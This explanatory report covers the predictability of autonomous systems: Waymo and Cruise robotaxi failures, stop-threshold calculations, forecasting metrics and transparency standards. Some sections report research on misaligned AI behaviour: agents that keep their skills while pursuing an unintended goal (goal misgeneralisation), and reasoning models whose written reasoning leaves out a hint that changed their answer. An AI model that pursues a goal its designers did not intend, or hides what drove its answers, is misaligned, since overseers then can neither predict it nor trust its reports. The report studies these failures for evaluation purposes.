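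Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, issued a recall because its cars failed to recognize closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that regulators recorded at least eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three of its cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. California banned the company's cars from freeways that month, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Since the cars could not reliably detect closed lanes, the regulator and the company kept them off freeways entirely, a limit that is easy to enforce.

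Delay matters because a car covers ground before it starts to brake. At speed $v$, with delay $t$ and braking rate $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop if it reacts at once. With a four-second delay it needs 97.5 metres, and it covers the first 60 at full speed.

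More sensitive detection reduces missed boundaries but causes more unnecessary stops. Let $p$ be the probability that the system can no longer drive properly, $H_{\text{continue}}$ the expected harm if it then carries on, and $H_{\text{stop}}$ the expected harm of stopping. If carrying on is otherwise harmless, stopping is the better choice when

$$p\,H_{\text{continue}} > H_{\text{stop}}$$

If carrying on would do 50 times as much harm as stopping, the car should stop once $p$ exceeds 2%. Stopping is more dangerous with fast traffic close behind. If carrying on would then do only 4 times as much harm as stopping, the threshold would rise to 25%. A designer who assumed that stopping was harmless would have the car stop whenever $p$ was above zero.

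The phrase "minimal risk condition" can encourage that assumption. It comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard that a stop has to meet. At level 4, the system handles its own fallback, while at level 3 a person has to be ready to take over. Smith argues that a car that waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. The term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which implies only that the risk has been reduced.

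### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fox Business, in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, summarises a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent:

1. The first collision happened in the next lane, one car length ahead. The taxi's sensors detected it, and the taxi slowed marginally a fraction of a second before it hit the woman. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident.
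2. The woman fell out of view of the laser sensor that detects objects. The taxi's left wheel ran over her before it came to a halt.
3. The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision. Its response was to pull over to the kerb instead of making an emergency stop in place.
4. Because of a location error, the software did not register that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. The taxi moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles an hour, dragging the woman underneath.
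5. A wide-angle camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her.

Cruise also stated that the taxi moved forward because its software had determined that the impact was from the side. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side collision because it gets the car out of traffic. Here it was harmful because the software did not recognise that a person was under the car.

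An evaluator who counted only completed stops would have recorded this one as a success, because the taxi did stop. The failure is visible only in the choice of response and the harm done while stopping. Tests of a fallback therefore have to include wrong inputs to it, such as a misclassified collision combined with an error in the car's location. Either error alone might be tolerable. If the software had correctly located the taxi in the kerb lane, it might have been less likely to move the taxi, even after misclassifying the collision.

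Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. According to Krisher (2023), the company told regulators that its cars would stay still in similar cases with the new software. This is a better default when a person has just disappeared from view during a collision, since any movement might injure them further. But it also makes a car more likely to block a lane.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, a junction where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, the car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

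In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post about the outage, Waymo explains that it introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars. The checks had worked in smaller outages. This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) filed with the same regulator. Together, the two filings give this sequence:

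| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way and delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or return them to depots |
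| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a "stoppage event". The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) introduced this measure, which counts any stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to move the car, which happened at least 63 times according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

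The SFCTA's summary of a public hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing counts 1,593 stops, an average of about two per car. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or a difficult merge. The 7,000 crossings therefore cannot be combined with the stops to calculate a success rate at dark signals.

The 96% is also weak evidence that the stops did little harm, because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one, and a car stopped at the kerb the same as one in the middle of a junction. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

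SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. SFMTA believes staff under-reported incidents because they were busy with the emergency, and it acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

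Waymo has since added alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout. In Wang's report *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company's director of product management says that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote workers at dark signals.

This removes the cause of the backlog, but it also removes a check at a time when traffic is unusually disorderly. Whether the cars are safer depends on how often remote workers had prevented a bad crossing. During the December outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). That fault may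 be unrelated to the changes made after the outage, but a car that crosses dark junctions without remote confirmation has to recognise a police officer directing traffic there.

### From one car to a fleet

In a Fortune report (2025), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the stalled cars as an "operational management failure" and not mainly a software failure. Each car could follow its instructions correctly while the fleet blocked the streets.

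As an invented example, suppose 20 remote workers take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, cars send 10 requests a minute and hardly have to wait. In a blackout they send 60, and the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes, even though the software in the cars hasn't changed.

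A plot of waiting time against the number of requests stays almost flat up to 40 a minute and then rises steeply. The failure is sudden but predictable, because an operator can work out the limit from the number of workers and how long they take over each request. The operator can then decide in advance what the cars should do before requests reach that level.

Stopped cars also make further stops more harmful. On a street with two lanes in one direction, the first stopped car leaves a lane free. A second car that stops beside it blocks the street, even for ambulances. Suppose carrying on would do 50 units of harm if the system were failing, the first stop does 1 unit, and the second does 10. By the rule above, the first car should stop when the probability of failure exceeds 2%, but the second only when it exceeds 20%. If engineers set the threshold by studying single cars, both would stop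 at 2%.

Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic signals, but for different lengths of time, and they don't all wait for answers from the same office. Cars with identical software tend to become uncertain in the same situations. Designers who treat the cars' requests for help as independent make the same mistake as the engineers of the Kuala Lumpur telephone exchange, who had not planned for a whole community placing bets at once.

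Smith noticed in images of the power outage that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so remote workers might have needed to release them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats each car separately. Smith also noted that remote help would have been unavailable if the outage had disabled all wireless communication.

Planning for dark signals alone would not solve the problem. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans suited to the size of a company's fleet and updated as the fleet grows. To test such a plan, an evaluator could measure the largest number of cars stopped in traffic at once, the longest wait for a remote answer, and the time taken to clear a street. An average over individual cars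 would miss all three, because it is the same whether 100 stops happen over a month or within ten minutes.

### Competence with the wrong objective

The Cruise taxi made a manoeuvre that did not suit the situation. A system can also perceive its situation well enough to act skilfully and still do the wrong thing, because it has learned an objective its designers did not intend.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a policy can fail outside its training conditions. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.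 The paper calls the rewarded goal the intended objective and the goal that best describes the agent's actions the behavioural objective.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin.

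Another experiment tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. The end wall was permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it reached it. This supports "go right" as the behavioural objective, though some other objective might fit the same behaviour.

To define goal misgeneralisation formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One explanation treats it as the path of an agent pursuing some goal, and the other as the output of a fixed rule with no goal. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average, the first explanation gives its paths a higher probability:

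$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They computed these probabilities in a small grid world, where the goal was one particular square.

| Behaviour after conditions change | Probability that the path is goal-directed | Reaches the real goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's new position | 0.9999 | Yes |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 0.9999 | No |
| Gets stuck | 0.07 | No |

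A measure of competence alone gives the first two policies the same score. Reward alone does not distinguish the second from the third, although they call for different remedies and carry different risks. An agent that gets stuck can cause accidents, but one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes. The formal test is impractical outside small examples because it has to cover every goal the agent might plausibly have.

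### A second score for CoinRun

In larger environments, evaluators can count the two failures separately. Langosco and colleagues recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it missed the coin and went to the end of the level. They counted capability failures on ordinary levels and goal failures on levels with randomly placed coins. An agent that always runs right can have very few capability failures, because the coin is at the end of an ordinary level.

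The number of coins collected is not enough as a second score by itself, because an agent may hit a coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59% of them, but a simple policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 56%.

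The last column of this table puts the simple policy at 0% and a perfect score at 100%:

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% | 0% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 8% |
| ACE agent pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% | 22% |
| ACE agent after a person chooses the goal | 71.70% | 36% |

Even the 8% probably overstates how much the standard agent sought the coin. It had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it survived longer than the random policy and had more chances to run into a coin. Langosco and colleagues use a fairer baseline, the rate at which an agent would collect an invisible coin. In one level, Armstrong and colleagues saw their agent keep jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

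ACE is a commercial method from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. It compares images from the old and new levels and proposes two possible goals, and a person can pick the right one. The agent trains further on the new levels without the real reward. Its results are better, but the extra training may also have improved its general skill, so a better goal may not explain the whole gain.

To design a second score, an evaluator must know the intended objective and find situations in which it differs from the likely alternatives. This is easy with a coin, but harder when the evaluator has not thought of the alternative objective, because the test may not include a situation that reveals it.

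### How a wrong objective survives training

In CoinRun, more varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that results improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level coped with coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

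*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare situations matter. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and going to the corner instead of the cheese loses reward in only a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward. Training never finds a perfect policy, so if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the agent can still have the wrong goal.

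For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.001. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most a thousandth of the available reward in training, which an evaluator would probably not notice. If 90% of the levels in deployment have the cheese away from the corner, and the agent loses 0.8 in each, the average loss is 0.72.

To correct this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues train on regret, the gap between an agent's reward in a level and the best reward possible there. A second program looks for levels where regret is high. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, those are levels with the cheese away from the corner, so these rare situations become common in training. The researchers prove that if this process gets within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal result, the agent's reward in use will also be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

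The guarantee covers only levels the second program can produce, and it requires the reward to be correct in all of them. Developers of a driverless taxi would need a simulator that can generate a citywide blackout and a reward that correctly scores the taxi's behaviour in one. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

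### Predicting the goal from the training history

A wrong objective would be easier to manage if people could predict it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned one goal, such as a red cross, and others learned a second goal afterwards. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

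Training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences between such pairs. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave every object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the chance that the agent prefers A to B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

With scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, this formula identified the more popular object in 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore behaved quite coherently outside training, but their behaviour did not always match their latest training goal. After training on the second goal, they were still somewhat drawn to features of the first, and shape usually influenced their choices more than colour.

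Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target. Features that the network learns quickly take more of the increase. Suppose the target is 5 and shape takes four-fifths of any increase:

| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of blue |
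|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Blue cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 |

When training on the blue cross begins in the second row, the object already has a value of 4 because of its shape. Only 1 more is needed, so blue gains 0.2 instead of 1. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. In the experiments, old values persisted and blocked new ones.

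Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 parameters to data from 298 agents. When they fitted the model only to agents with one training goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, so the model may not capture the effects of order properly.

Brown and Young's study, which found a preference for shape over colour, used one type of network and one simple kind of maze. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference. They trained an agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. A developer who had relied on Brown and Young's finding would have wrongly predicted that the agent would choose the line.

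## Measures of how predictable a system is

To score a prediction about a system, an evaluator must get it in writing before the system acts, then compare it with what happens. Much work on AI transparency instead examines what developers publish or what a system can explain.

### Disclosure, explanation and foresight

People use "transparency" to mean at least three things. Disclosure means that information about a system is available. Explanation means that someone can find out why the system acted as it did. Foresight, or transparency of behaviour, means that someone can tell beforehand what the system will do.

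Legal duties often concern disclosure. For example, the EU's AI Act lists 12 pieces of information that a system's instructions for use must contain. *Transparency in healthcare AI* tested a simplified version of this list by asking the intended readers of the instructions where in the document they would look for the information they needed.

A system can be fully disclosed and explained without people being able to predict when it will be wrong. For example, the developer of a pedestrian detector that always answers "no pedestrian" could publish the whole program in one line and give the same explanation for every answer. Anyone could predict its answers, but to predict which ones will be wrong, they would need to know where the pedestrians are, which is what the detector is supposed to detect.

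*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes this point about simple classifiers in general. In it, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a research programme in which evaluators predict whether a system's result will be valid, meaning correct, safe or otherwise acceptable. If a delivery robot loses a parcel, Zhou and colleagues care more about whether anyone could have anticipated the loss than about whether someone can explain it afterwards.

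### The levels of IEEE 7001

The best-known attempt to make transparency testable is IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems that the engineering association IEEE (2022) published in March 2022. In *IEEE P7001* (2021), Winfield and other members of the group that drafted it describe five sets of people with different needs: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each set has its own scale from 0 to 5. These are shortened versions of two of the draft scales, as they apply to robots:

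| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A timed log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
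| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The scales are independent, so a robot can reach level 4 for investigators and level 1 for users. It complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so Winfield and colleagues say a claim of compliance by itself would be misleading.

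One worked example is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot that runs on remote computers. RoboTED gets transparency level 2 for users because it comes with a manual and an interactive guide. It gets level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, and level 2 for investigators because it keeps a log. These features are useful, but a parent could not use them to predict how the chatbot will answer a frightened child.

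A system with a high transparency level may still be hard to predict, partly because an assessor checks only whether a feature is present. The draft requires the information to be honest, but an honest forecast can still be wrong. The standard also mostly concerns explaining past behaviour, and an investigator who can reconstruct one accident from a full log may still be unable to say when the next will happen. IEEE says the general principle is that people should always be able to understand "why and how the system behaved the way it did". IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* illustrates the need with driverless cars whose data recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

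The drafters knew about some of these gaps. They debated whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but do not understand its emergent behaviour, as may be the case with a deep neural network. They also worried that an explanation adds an interpretation, which may be biased or mistaken, and cited a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model.

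Two of the user levels, the manual and the "what would you do if…?" function, concern future behaviour. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) likewise reserves the top of its six-level scale for systems that can explain future and hypothetical behaviour as well as past behaviour. Under the draft standard, an evaluator checks only whether the "what would you do if…?" function exists. An evaluator could also use such a function to measure predictability by asking the robot what it would do in 200 situations, staging those situations, and counting how often the answer was right.

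### Calibration error, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability $f_i$ that a system will succeed at task $i$, and the outcome $v_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Evaluators commonly use three scores.

Calibration error measures whether the probabilities match the success rates. The evaluator sorts the $n$ tasks into groups with similar forecasts. If group $k$ has $n_k$ tasks, an average forecast of $\bar f_k$ and a success rate of $\bar v_k$, the expected calibration error is

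$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\left|\bar f_k-\bar v_k\right|$$

Discrimination measures whether successes get higher forecasts than failures. The usual score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the AUC from the pathology study applied to forecasts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, so a useless ranking scores 0.5.

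The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-v_i)^2$$

Now take a system that succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and always gives its chance of success as 80%.

1. Every task is in one group, with an average forecast of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.8, so the calibration error is 0.
2. Every success ties with every failure, so the AUROC is 0.5.
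3. The squared gap is 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, so the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help someone who only has time to check 20 of the 100 answers choose which 20. Any 20 will contain four errors on average. The table compares this constant forecaster with two invented alternatives for the same system.

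| Forecaster | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Errors among the 20 answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 80% for every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 4 on average |
| Informative: 95% for 80 tasks, of which 76 succeed, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 succeed | 0 | 0.875 | 0.07 | 16 |
| Overconfident: 99% for the same 80 tasks and 90% for the other 20 | 0.17 | 0.875 | 0.17 | 16 |

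The overconfident forecaster has a slightly worse Brier score than the constant one, although it finds four times as many errors. This is possible because the Brier score combines two things. When every task in a group has the same forecast,

$$\text{BS}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar f_k-\bar v_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\bar v_k(1-\bar v_k)$$

The left-hand sum penalises poor calibration. The right-hand sum gets smaller as the forecaster better separates likely successes from likely failures. The overconfident forecaster loses 0.10 on calibration. An engineer could correct this by relabelling its 99% forecasts as 95% and its 90% forecasts as 20%, but relabelling would not help the constant forecaster.

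Brier scores are also hard to compare between systems. For a system that succeeds 98% of the time, a constant forecast scores about 0.02, which beats the informative forecaster in the table although it identifies no errors. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so forecasts of its success can score a perfect 0. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for forecasters of language models' success, mentions a rescaled version by Winkler, which gives 1 to a perfect forecaster and 0 to one that always states the average success rate.

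Their main measure scores the system and its forecaster together. The operator sets a tolerable error rate, such as 5%, and the forecaster rejects the tasks with the lowest forecasts until the error rate on the rest is within the limit. The score is the share of tasks that remain, so a system that always fails gets 0, however predictable it is. In the example, 80 of the 100 tasks remain with the informative forecaster, with exactly 5% errors, and none remain with the constant forecaster, because it gives every task the same forecast and so can't rank them. The score is equivalent to coverage in selective classification, except that the decision to abstain can come from outside the system.

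### Forecasts from the system itself

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models for the probability that they would succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). In the GPT and Llama families, more capable models were generally no better at predicting their own success. More capable Claude models did seem less overconfident and better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

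In another experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. A completed task earned a dollar and a failed one cost a dollar, so a contract with a probability of success $p$ was worth $2p-1$ dollars on average. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do half of them. Accepting or refusing every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered.

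The models saw the results of their earlier contracts. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little but became much choosier, accepting about half by the fifth contract. Its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. Its ranking of the contracts had been informative from the start, but a model makes no use of its ranking when it accepts nearly every contract. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the poor results came mainly from overly high forecasts.

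Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts improve as a task goes on. They gave ten models longer software tasks, with up to 70 uses of a tool such as a code editor, and asked for a new forecast after each use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Discrimination was significantly better at the end than at the beginning for only four of the ten models. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than others. The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later models may be better calibrated.

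Asking a model broader questions about its ability does not seem to work better. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to rate their own skill at a task from its description, and found the ratings to be comparatively unreliable predictors of success.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives other reasons not to rely only on a system's forecasts of its own performance. Training on human preferences has made some language models' calibration significantly worse. Training a system to forecast its own performance also conflicts with training it to succeed, because failing reliably improves the forecasts as much as succeeding reliably does. And a system that becomes confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, as many image models did when tested with artificial cloud, gives its worst forecasts when operators most need good ones.

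### Forecasts from an outside model

An outside forecaster, which this literature calls an assessor, is a separate model that learns from the system's record of successes and failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses such forecasters to define unpredictability. Let $\mathcal{F}_b$ be all the forecasters that someone could build with a budget $b$ of data, computing power and so on, and let $S$ be a score such as the Brier score. The unpredictability of a system is the best average score that any of them could achieve:

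$$\mathbb{Q}=\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_b}\mathbb{E}\left[S(f,v)\right]$$

The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with an average performance of 62.5%. Car A does badly on winding roads and car B in fog, so a simple formula with one variable predicts each of them well. Predicting cars C and D takes both variables. The results for cars E and F have no simple pattern in either variable. Someone who knows only the weather therefore can't predict car C well, but someone who also has a map can. This fits Tate's view that how useful information is depends on the observer.

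Some unpredictability remains even for an ideal forecaster. If success depends on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is always 0.7, and its Brier score is 0.21. Nobody can search every possible forecaster, so an evaluator reports the score of the best one found. A poor score may therefore reflect a weak forecaster rather than an unpredictable system.

A few well-chosen facts about a task can help a lot in predicting whether an AI system will complete it. Burnell and colleagues (2022), whose results the paper summarises, predicted which AI agents would complete navigation tasks in a simulated arena. Forecasting the overall success rate every time gave a Brier score of 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176. Adding the size, distance and position of the reward lowered the score to 0.154, almost as good as the 0.148 they got with every available feature.

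An outside forecaster can also save money, because it can reject tasks before the system runs on them. In a test with four versions of the language model GPT-3 on a data-formatting job, the models' own confidence was a slightly better predictor than the outside forecaster, with Brier scores of 0.096 to 0.122 against 0.125 to 0.144. But rejecting only the tasks with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures without running GPT-3 on them, and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy was 69% on the remaining tasks, compared with 55% on all tasks.

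The programme's largest study is by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published it in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), describes each question by what it demands of whoever answers it:

1. The researchers wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. Each runs from 0 to "5 or above" and comes with worked examples.
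2. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Another rating records how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple choice makes any question easier.
3. The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions and recorded which answers were right.
4. For each model, they trained a random forest, a forecaster that averages many decision trees, to turn the ratings into a probability of success.

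The ratings also produce a profile of each model. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. A person can predict failure before the model answers, and can also explain it, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model has only level 2.

On questions similar to those in its training data, the ADeLe forecaster, a random forest, had an average AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.01. A language model fine-tuned to forecast success from the question's text had the same AUROC, but it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.88. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) later used the same ratings to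 forecast a model's risk of failure before it answers.

Forecasts of overall success rates can be very accurate. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated success rates on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. On two of the sets, the researchers hid one AI agent's overall rate and supplied the results and descriptions of the others. On the third, they hid an agent's rate on one type of task. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual rates. Forecasting the average of the other agents would have been wrong by 12 to 20 percentage points. Forecasts of overall rates help a buyer choose between agents, but they don't identify the tasks on which the chosen agent will fail.

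### People as forecasters

In most everyday use, only the user forecasts what the system will do. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust in terms of this forecast, as a user's belief that a system will behave as expected in a risky or uncertain situation. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. The studies reviewed in the paper suggest that users' beliefs depend on more than the error rate. Users lost more trust when a system became less reliable than they gained when it improved by a similar amount, and false alarms reduced trust more than missed events did.

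A natural remedy is to give people a simpler system and show them how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments on statistical models that estimate the price of New York apartments. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants either saw its formula or did not. They guessed the model's estimate, then saw it and gave their own estimate of the price.

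People who saw the formula of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates. But participants who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had more information to take in. Predicting a model's output and recognising when it is wrong are therefore different skills, as with the detector that always answers "no pedestrian", and evaluators have to test them separately.

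Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise several studies of language models with similar findings. Carlini (2024) found that people did only marginally better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people who had seen some of a model's answers overestimated how well it would do on others, especially with larger models and when errors had serious consequences. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that a model's explanation for a statement did not help people judge reliably whether the statement was true, even when the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated.

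*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that language models tend to fail more often on questions that people rate as difficult, so people could use their sense of difficulty to predict failures. However, they do not use it well when they look for errors. Part of the reason may be that a model can answer a hard question and still fail an easy one, which a human expert rarely does. Someone who has seen a model solve a difficult problem may therefore not check its arithmetic.

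### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reveals what really influenced the answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that language models can imitate human explanations without giving the actual reasons for their answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had probably influenced it, and they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A person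 who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence, and would have had no reason to expect a different answer without the hint.

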